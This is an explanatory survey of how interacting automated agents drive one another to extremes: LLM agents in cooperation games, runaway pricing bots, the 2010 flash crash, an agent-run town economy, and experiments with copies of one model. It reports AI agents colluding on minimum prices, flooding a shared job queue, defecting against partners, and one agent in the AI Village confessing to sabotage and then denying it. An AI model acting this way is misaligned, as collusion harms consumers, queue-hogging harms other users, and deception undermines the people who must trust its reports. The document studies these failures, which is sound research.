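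The outcome also depends on whom agents compare themselves with. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, simulated copying among five models in a version of the six-player collective risk game. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute nothing in the last round. At a 90 per cent risk of disaster, groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent when the models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, with agents drawn into random groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed almost exactly its fair share. An agent in a single group can get ahead by harming its partners more than itself, but in a larger population it also competes with agents in other groups, which it hasn't harmed.

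Copying successful groups instead of successful individuals could therefore help sustain cooperation. In the mathematical model in *When groups attract* (2026), agents support cooperation when they choose a successful group and copy any of its members, but they tend to copy defectors when they look for the most successful individual. Huynh and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2026 language-model experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues, in which prompts became selfish under individual selection but stayed cooperative under group selection.

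### The donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), an earlier study, let language models rewrite the strategies they copied. Twelve agents, all running the same model, played the donor game. Each started with 10 units. In every round the agents formed pairs, and one member of each pair, the donor, could give up some of its units so that the other received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so a recipient couldn't repay its donor. But donors saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, and how its partner in that turn had behaved before, so they could reward generosity.

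After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs per model.

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups became much richer over the generations, Gemini 1.5 Flash groups changed little, and GPT-4o groups became slightly poorer in all five runs. The Claude runs also differed greatly. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent of their units in the three runs that developed cooperation, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two that did not.

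Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group whose initial generosity is below some threshold ends in mutual defection. This would be path dependence of the kind seen in the coordination game, with two attractors and a tipping point between them. But five runs are weak evidence, because even if initial generosity had no effect, the three most generous groups would still be the three successful ones one time in ten. A stronger test would start many groups at chosen levels of generosity.

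Selection may not be the only cause of the rise. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Rewriting strategies could therefore make a population more or less generous even if survival were random.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve arithmetic problems. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to each one. When an agent went bankrupt, an agent with a rewritten version of a profitable agent's prompt replaced it. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for output length, it fell from 37 to 10 per cent, because prompts that shortened the working also caused more mistakes. As a control,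 the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. That change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it is large enough to show why such a control is needed.

### GovSim

Language models can also ruin a shared resource without copying each other. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents harvest a shared resource each month and then discuss it. In one scenario, they fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons, and the remaining fish double every month until they reach that limit. When the lake is full, each agent can safely catch 10 tons a month. Across three such scenarios, the best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, and many models never got past the first month. Adding a greedy newcomer cut GPT-4o's rate to 33 per cent, while allowing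 agents to talk reduced overuse by 21 per cent. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Prompts, training data and real deployments

The prompts alone can't explain why the same set of programs reached 91 per cent welfare in groups of four and 15 per cent in groups of 64. But their wording could still affect the results. Willis and colleagues told the models to be selfish or collective, and in the common pool game, the prompt word "collective" itself produced programs closer to the Selfish ones than to the other Collective ones for all three models.

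Other experiments show that the prompt and the game can greatly change the outcome. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) simulated selection among 12 agents playing the two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma. When aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents started in equal numbers, the aggressive ones seldom took over. They did so in only 2 to 12 per cent of runs with GPT-5.4 Mini, even though that model's Selfish programs dominated two of Willis and colleagues' large-group games. In a two-player game, a strategy can retaliate against the partner that defected, whereas retaliation in an anonymous group punishes everyone.

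When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggression took over in 12 per cent of runs with strategies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote directly, but in 59 per cent when the prompt had the model criticise and revise them first. By chance alone, aggression would have taken over in 67 per cent of runs. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026) reports that cooperation persisted among 50 GPT-4o agents over 100 generations, but that its stability depended on the network and on whether the prompts were in English, French or Hindi.

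A second objection is that the models have read about these games, as in the dispute over the naming game. Willis and colleagues' prompt names the public goods game, so its programs may well contain textbook strategies. This makes the study a poor test of whether models can work out a strategy themselves, but it matters less for the effects of copying, which depend on what the programs earn rather than where their strategies came from. Pilgrim and colleagues avoided most of the problem by never telling their agents about the payments or the risk of bankruptcy, so the agents couldn't have been following a remembered strategy for that market. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) hid the payoff rules of a common pool game for the same reason, so its agents had to learn the consequences of harvesting from experience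 and from what happened to others.

The hardest objection to answer is that real users rarely copy strategies this way. They seldom know how well other people's agents are doing, and switching takes effort. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, and they present the results as a guide to where selection leads, not as a forecast of how fast or whether it will get there. Vallinder and Hughes point out that selection could also come from companies that replace the prompts or models of underperforming agents. None of these studies measures how often either happens. (Agents can also copy one another during a single task, as a later section on cheating describes.)

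### Punishment, reputation and contracts

If selection favours whichever strategies are profitable under the rules, changing the rules can change which strategies spread. In the four-player public goods game, for example, a contract that made each defector give the others 0.6 points would turn the half-point gain from defecting into a loss.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such changes in four social dilemmas with two or three players. They told six models to maximise their own points. To simulate selection, they then increased the share of models that earned more than average. The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0 per cent (everyone defects) to 100 per cent (everyone cooperates).

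| Rule | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

Selection made a bad outcome slightly worse under the original rules but led to almost full cooperation under the other three. The groups were small, so the experiment doesn't show whether those three would prevent the collapse in groups of 64.

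Reputation was less effective. When players changed partners every round and could see each new partner's record, payoffs reached only 32 per cent, and fell to 23 per cent when the records also covered the partner's earlier partners. Tewolde and colleagues assigned partners at random, so a defector with a bad record still had partners. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, agents could gossip and cut ties with partners they distrusted, and reputation prevented collapse in all three scenarios tested. Removing any one part of that system reduced cooperation.

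The effect of punishment depends on how agents use it. Gupta and colleagues report that punishment and learning from successful peers can produce cooperation across different models. Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. Claude groups became richer on average, although they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini groups punished in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer.

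Contracts have a limit too, because nobody can write one that covers every situation. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when a contract can't distinguish all the circumstances that matter, no common set of rules can fully eliminate the loss of welfare. It therefore argues for agents that also give weight to others' welfare. Where strategies are selected by individual payoff, such agents would have to earn enough to avoid being replaced.

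## Trading and pricing programs: a runaway book price and the crash of 6 May 2010

Programs can push one another to extremes even when each follows a fixed rule and doesn't learn or copy strategies. If the rules respond to what other programs do, they can form a feedback loop that nobody designed. One of the simplest known examples involved two booksellers.

### A textbook for $23 million

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the prices until the sellers' rules became clear, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589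 times profnath's new one.

Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. A price growing this fast doubles in less than three days, and a price of $100 passes $23 million after 52 rounds. The two rules fit the observed prices closely. Applying them in turn to the first price, $1,730,045.91, gives $3,536,674 after five steps, compared with bordeebook's actual price of $3,536,675.57 at the end of the second day.

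Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath probably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its good customer ratings to attract an order. It would then have had to buy the book from someone else, so it would have needed to charge more than profnath.

Prices set this way rise without limit when the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and fall towards zero when it is below 1. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, bordeebook's markup only had to exceed about 0.17 per cent for the prices to keep rising. Neither rule depended on whether the book was selling, so the lack of buyers at a million dollars did not bring the price down.

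The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed the problem. Bordeebook's price then fell to $134.97, still 1.270589 times profnath's, so bordeebook's program had apparently not changed.

Eisen points out that the programs had no "sanity check" on their prices. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the escalation. For example, if profnath had never charged more than $200, bordeebook's price would have stopped at $254.12.

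### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

A much larger feedback loop may have contributed to the "flash crash", in which American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The E-mini trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and its price usually moves slightly before the prices of the shares in the index.

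Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in a joint report that September. Prices had been falling since the morning amid worries about Greek government debt, and there were fewer offers to buy than usual. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

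At first, there were enough buyers. Some were investors who wanted to hold the contracts, and others were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and seldom hold much for long. Arbitrageurs also bought contracts in Chicago while selling the equivalent shares or funds in New York, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

The high-frequency traders soon began to sell what they had bought, and from 2:41 to the end of 2:44 the E-mini fell by about 3 per cent. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. The price fell another 1.7 per cent in those 15 seconds.

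By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. CME Group, which runs the exchange, told Congress that the price had just dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2 per cent, in roughly half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts. The exchange's safety system then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the plunge.

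Many individual shares had yet to reach their lowest prices. Investors had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level, and there were now few buyers. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent higher or lower than at 2:40. Shares could trade at a cent because of stub quotes, which are offers so far from a share's value that the traders who post them don't expect anyone to accept them.

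### How trading volume sped up the selling

A program that sells a fixed share of trading volume slows down when the market is quiet, which makes it seem cautious. But volume also includes contracts that traders buy and immediately resell, so the program sold more as traders passed contracts among themselves more often.

Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and each contract that the program sells leads to m contracts of trading in total, counting the sale itself and all the resales. If the program sells s contracts in one minute, its sales in the next are

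s′ = 0.09 × (10,000 + m·s)

If nobody resells, m is 1 and the program settles at about 990 contracts a minute. It settles at about 1,960 when m is 6 and 9,000 when m is 10. Once m passes 11.1, sales grow without limit, because each contract the program sells causes it to sell more than one in the next minute. As with the book, the threshold is where a product equals 1. Nobody has measured m for that afternoon, and the program could have done a lot of damage without reaching the threshold.

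According to the joint report, the same company had once sold at least as many contracts in a day, using methods that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 took more than five hours that day, while the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. The comparison supports the report's account, although the market was also under more stress on 6 May.

CME Group rejected this account in a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's trading and less than 9 per cent of trading during the sale. The timing of the sale also complicates the explanation. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold most of the other 40,000 while prices were recovering. It followed the same rule during the crash and the recovery, so we can't use the rule to explain the crash without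 also explaining why buyers disappeared and then came back.

### Did high-frequency traders cause the crash?

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used confidential records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. They classified 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, based on the three earlier days so that behaviour during the crash couldn't affect the classification.

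These traders behaved as usual during the crash. The statistical relationship between price changes and their buying and selling was the same as on the earlier days. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and slower traders of a similar type never held more than 1,500. But in the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. The traders who usually absorb such imbalances had far too little capacity for one this large.

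Shortly before the pause, as prices fell further, the high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. Each firm was limiting its own risk, as it did every day, but this added to the selling when there were hardly any buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues don't claim that these sales caused the fall, because prices and holdings affect each other.

The paper's data cover only completed trades, so they can't show who cancelled offers to buy. The paper also doesn't independently confirm the joint report, which relied partly on an early version of the paper.

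### Broken links between markets

Another explanation concerns the arbitrageurs, who normally connect a large seller in Chicago with buyers in New York. Menkveld (2017) explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that when this link weakens, the seller reaches only local buyers, and the same sale moves the price much further.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, found signs of this. Seconds before the crash, the prices of identical or nearly identical investments began to differ between exchanges by unusually large amounts. This happened with the E-mini and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, and with the 31 companies in the index whose shares fell hardest. The shares whose prices first began to differ between exchanges were also the first to crash.

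The gap between the E-mini and SPY was widest during the recovery. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that traders could then buy the E-mini for over 1 per cent less than buyers were offering for SPY. Arbitrageurs usually close much smaller gaps almost at once. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that Waddell & Reed lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling too cheaply, because it sold most of its contracts in these minutes. They also found that half of its orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price and wait for a buyer, so its program didn't always accept whatever price was on offer.

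Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. The price gaps came before the crash, but a growing shortage of buyers could have caused both. The theory still helps explain how a sale that was small compared with the day's trading could move prices so far, because only the buyers the seller could reach at that moment mattered.

### The charges against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini contracts from London. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means giving a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel before anyone accepts them. The CFTC (2015) alleged that his program typically placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders at neighbouring prices. Other traders would see what looked like a large amount for sale and might lower their own prices.

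According to Hedgeweek's report on the later court order, the program ran for more than four hours on 6 May and changed its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth from $170 million to more than $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all the E-mini contracts on offer. Sarao cancelled them at 2:40, shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). In the criminal case, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the light sentence to his help in identifying other market cheats and says only that his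 trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They examined E-mini orders as well as completed trades, millisecond by millisecond. In the hour before the crash, sell orders came to heavily outnumber buy orders, but only at prices well away from the current one. On the days they sampled, such imbalances had little or no relationship with how the price moved next. They find the joint report's explanation consistent with the data.

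Some programs could still have watched for such distant orders and left the market because of them. But Sarao's admissions weaken the case that he was the main cause. He admitted manipulating the E-mini price on at least 12 days between 2010 and 2014, according to the CFTC (2016), and only one of those days had a crash like this.

Aldrich and colleagues compare the market that afternoon to a system near a critical point, where any of millions of actions could have set off the fall. If they are right, looking for one culprit may be a mistake, because removing one trader might have delayed the crash or left someone else to start it.

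### Trading pauses

The pause on 6 May came from a safety system called Stop Logic. It checks whether a chain of stop orders is about to carry the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction. If so, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers for five seconds, during which traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. An auction then sets a single reopening price, as at the start of the day.

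CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery, because it gave traders time to place new offers to buy. The sequence of events fits this explanation, but Aldrich and colleagues noticed that the reporting of trades also changed at almost the same time. As the crash began, reports of trades in SPY arrived later and later, so traders saw old prices mixed with new ones. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. The pause might also have been needed to correct the data, and Aldrich and colleagues describe their findings on this point as preliminary.

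Exchanges have used pauses many times since. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, steep falls in the S&P 500 triggered 15-minute halts in all American share trading on four days. On 9 April 2025, an announcement that the United States would suspend some of its new tariffs made prices jump, and the data company Databento recorded several automatic pauses in stock index futures on CME Group's exchange. The pauses worked as designed, but it is unclear what would have happened without them.

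The 2010 pause gave buyers time to return to the market where it took place, but a pause in one market can also worsen a fall in others. On 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9 per cent against the dollar in early Asian trading and soon regained much of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, concluded in 2017 that a pause in currency futures trading in Chicago appeared to have added to the fall. Some programs that traded the pound elsewhere used the futures price as a guide and stopped offering to buy when it disappeared.

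### When AI traders act alike

The programs of 2010 followed rules that people had written separately. If many firms now use the same AI models, or train similar ones on the same data, their programs could all respond to trouble in the same way at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to hold more and more similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks.

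Firms that make decisions in similar ways are more likely to withdraw from a market at the same time. Suppose ten firms supply most of the offers to buy, and each has a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing on a bad day. If they decide independently, all ten will withdraw on an average of one in ten billion bad days. If they run the same model on the same data and always make the same choice, all ten will withdraw on an average of one bad day in ten. A regulator who tested each firm separately would find the same 10 per cent risk in both cases.

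Trading programs that learn can also come to behave alike without sharing a model. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) simulated markets in which several traders with private information used Q-learning. The traders learned to earn more than they would under competition, although they didn't communicate and weren't programmed to cooperate. One reason was a shared learning bias. When aggressive trading lost money through bad luck, the traders tended to abandon it permanently, much as agents in the climbing game give up on the best action after a few large penalties. They all then traded too cautiously, so market prices reflected less of their private information.

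The warning and the simulation both concern a risk that similar traders could create, but neither measures how similar different firms' current AI systems are.

### A town where higher demand stops at the till

Feedback between agents can also be too weak. In a healthy economy, a rise in demand should spread, as busy shops raise wages or prices and workers spend what they earn. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) tested whether this happens when language models make the decisions. The researchers put 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses and 3,981 priced menu items. The agents could work shifts, buy food, send each other money and talk. Some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. The simulation tracked every rupee.

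In two-week runs with different tourist arrival rates, business revenue was 4.62 times as high when there were twelve times as many tourists. About 1.5 times as many businesses made a sale, and each of these took in about three times as much. Wages were only 1.03 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the share of revenue paid out as wages fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Owners changed only about 0.3 per cent of menu prices whether there were few tourists or many.

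The agents rarely tried to change prices, using the price-setting tool for about 18 of some 28,000 actions in a typical run. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation's menus were also designed to be sticky, and that they can't separate the effect of this from that of the agents' passivity. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when business is good, but haven't tested whether this would change the result.

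In another experiment, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Almost two weeks later, these agents still had 96.7 per cent of the money. On average, they had spent about 200 rupees more than the other agents, or 4 per cent of the gift, and this difference could be due to chance. Human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of such a windfall.

The kind of repeated multiplication that drove the book price up also explains why so little happened here. If agents spend 4 per cent of any extra income, and all of that spending becomes income for other agents who do the same, a gift of 100 rupees leads to only about 4 rupees of spending in total. At the human rates, the total would be between 25 and 100 rupees. The effect should be even weaker in this town because money that agents spent at a business seldom reached its workers.

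When Regmi and colleagues replaced the language model Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, median wealth fell by 23 per cent and agents moved up or down the wealth ranking much more often. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but six pairs of runs were too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The ranking of agents by wealth changed more in longer runs. After two weeks it was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation averaged 0.83 in four 12-week runs and was 0.75 in a single 26-week run. Most studies of such towns stop after two weeks, and a researcher who had done so here would have concluded that the agents' positions were fixed.

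## Copies of one model sharing code, queues and servers

Agents that run the same model can make the same choices in many settings besides trading. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an experiment in which 30 copies of a model started building a computer game at the same time. Programmers usually make changes on a branch, a separate, named line of work, and 18 of the 30 agents named theirs "mvp-game-loop".

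A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and the software then picks one partly at random. Copies of a model given the same text therefore have the same probabilities. According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their model, their context (the text they have been given) and their scaffolding (the software that connects the model to tools and memory). If all three are the same, the agents' choices differ only by chance, and chance makes little difference when one option is much more likely than the others. If a model chooses a certain name 60 per cent of the time, 18 of 30 copies will choose it on average, however many other names are available.

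This similarity helps when agents need to match, as in the naming game, but it is harmful when they need to do different things or when the most likely choice is a mistake. Most of the copies then make at once an error that one person in a group might make, and a copy that checks the work may well overlook it.

Anthropic saw the same tendency in other tasks. When agents wrote short stories with no guidance on the subject, several of them, in several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a group had to create something impressive, more than half built either a program that draws images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile its own source code. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

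In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, even though they could communicate, which greatly reduced their rewards. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. An agent that plans to defect in the tenth round will get 5 points if its partner cooperates. If its partner is a copy with the same plan, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

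These are striking examples, not measured rates. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models, but still to act more alike than people would.

### How much an extra copy adds

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often copies make the same mistakes. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means the errors were unrelated and 1 means both agents always failed on the same questions.

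Averaging the judgements of N agents with unrelated errors makes the variance of the error N times smaller. If the errors are correlated, part of the variance is common to all the agents and doesn't average out. The number of independent agents that would be as useful as N correlated ones is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.7, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent agents, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The betting results fit this. Groups of 5 to 40 copies were right 66 to 70 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent, at 70 per cent.

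Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers rated as better in its training data. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. Pairs of agents from different model families had a correlation of about 0.40, compared with 0.68 for copies. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, also lowered the correlation, from 0.60 to 0.44. All the questions had two options and came from a test of common misconceptions, which may have increased the correlation.

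Jo argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Suppose that half the questions are easy, with an error rate of 10 per cent, and half are hard, with an error rate of 90 per cent. Two agents with nothing else in common would still have an error correlation of 0.64, because both tend to fail on the hard questions. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that agents think alike. But the cause doesn't matter to someone combining their answers, because averaging doesn't remove the shared errors in either case.

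Using different models may also help less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, even when they are different models.

### Crowding a shared queue

Anthropic also had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they soon set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

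Each agent had a reason to send more requests. If the system picks at random from the requests it receives, an agent that doubles its request rate while the others don't will get nearly twice as many jobs accepted. If every agent doubles its rate, each gets the same share as before, and the system receives twice as many requests and has to turn more away. Congestion on the two roads sent drivers elsewhere, but here it led agents to send more requests, so the feedback was positive.

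One possible remedy is a forum where the agents agree on rules, although Anthropic notes that this depends on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate. Computer networks have long used another remedy, random waits, which let identical programs act differently. Each sender waits for a random time after a failed attempt, and for longer after each further failure.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

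Something similar happened to Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request for a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. The backlog delayed some responses, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests when it had fewer cars, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

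A queue of this kind can go from harmless to severe quite suddenly. Suppose 800 cars share 70 assistants, and each request takes one assistant a minute to answer. If every moving car asks for help once every 20 minutes, the assistants keep up, and only about 38 cars are waiting at any moment. The assistants can release at most 70 cars a minute, so if each moving car asks every 10 minutes, at most 700 can keep moving and at least 100 are waiting. If each asks every 5 minutes, at least 450 are waiting. The first doubling of requests per moving car adds about 60 waiting cars, and the second adds about 350.

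The numbers of cars and assistants in the example are similar to the real ones, but the rest is invented. According to The Voice of San Francisco, which covered a city hearing in March 2026, just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area, and the company has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages, each lasting at least two minutes according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but only about 800 cars entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

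People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, and Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city's emergency staff also had trouble reaching Waymo, and one spent 53 minutes on hold.

By Waymo's own account, therefore, its cars did overload remote support, as reported. It is less clear how many of the stoppages the overload caused. Waymo told the state regulator that nobody could be certain every car that received help had needed it. At the hearing, it declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars each assistant supported.

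The cars may also have worsened one another's delays. Smith observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have needed to free certain cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also speculates that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could have made delays spiral beyond what the shortage of assistants alone would cause.

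Waymo has since changed the system so it can alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, and cars then don't need to request help at dark traffic lights. This prevents the spike in requests, but a mistake in an alert would also reach every car. Other emergencies still cause problems. In November 2026, Waymo suspended all service in San Francisco ahead of several storms, after its cars had caused backups during flooding the week before (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026).

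### Agreeing on prices and on wrong answers

In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, which they all bought at the same cost. Each agent aimed to maximise its own profit. In theory, such sellers keep undercutting each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

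Identical agents may find it easier to collude, since each can expect the others to respond as it would. But Anthropic didn't compare groups of identical agents with groups that mixed different models, so its experiment doesn't show how much the similarity contributed. The trading programs described in the previous section learned to avoid competing without sharing a model.

Agents can also agree too readily on a wrong answer. A hidden-profile test gives every agent the facts that favour the wrong option and divides the facts that favour the right one among them. Suppose four agents choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of the first candidate, and each knows a different strength of the second. Each agent prefers the first candidate because it knows of only one strength in the second, but if the agents pooled their information, they would see that the second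 has four.

Anthropic ran 400 such episodes per model, in which groups of four agents discussed the options and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents, one of the company's most capable models, chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. The task itself was easy, as a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Following the majority probably adds to the problem, but the agents would start on the wrong side even without it, because they all draw the same reasonable conclusion from the shared facts.

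The agents would do better in this test if they gave more weight to information that only one member reports, but that would make them easier to deceive. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Agents therefore need to judge when to trust a source rather than simply become more or less trusting.

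Mixing models doesn't prevent this kind of failure. In the AI Village, a long-running project, 27 agents based on various models share a group chat and work towards common goals. Kozobarich describes one of their games in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, in which some agents were secretly saboteurs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the chat that it was one, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped message, but the group still came to doubt its records, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. The AI Village is not a controlled experiment, so it can't show whether a group of identical agents would have done worse.

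### Teams that write code

Building software is a demanding test of coordination because one agent's code often depends on another's. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers tried five models and three sets of instructions, one of which made a single agent chief executive.

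When an agent finishes a change, it opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main version of the code. In runs with 80 agents, two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but left most unmerged. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned those pull requests. The share that they merged fell steeply as the number of agents grew.

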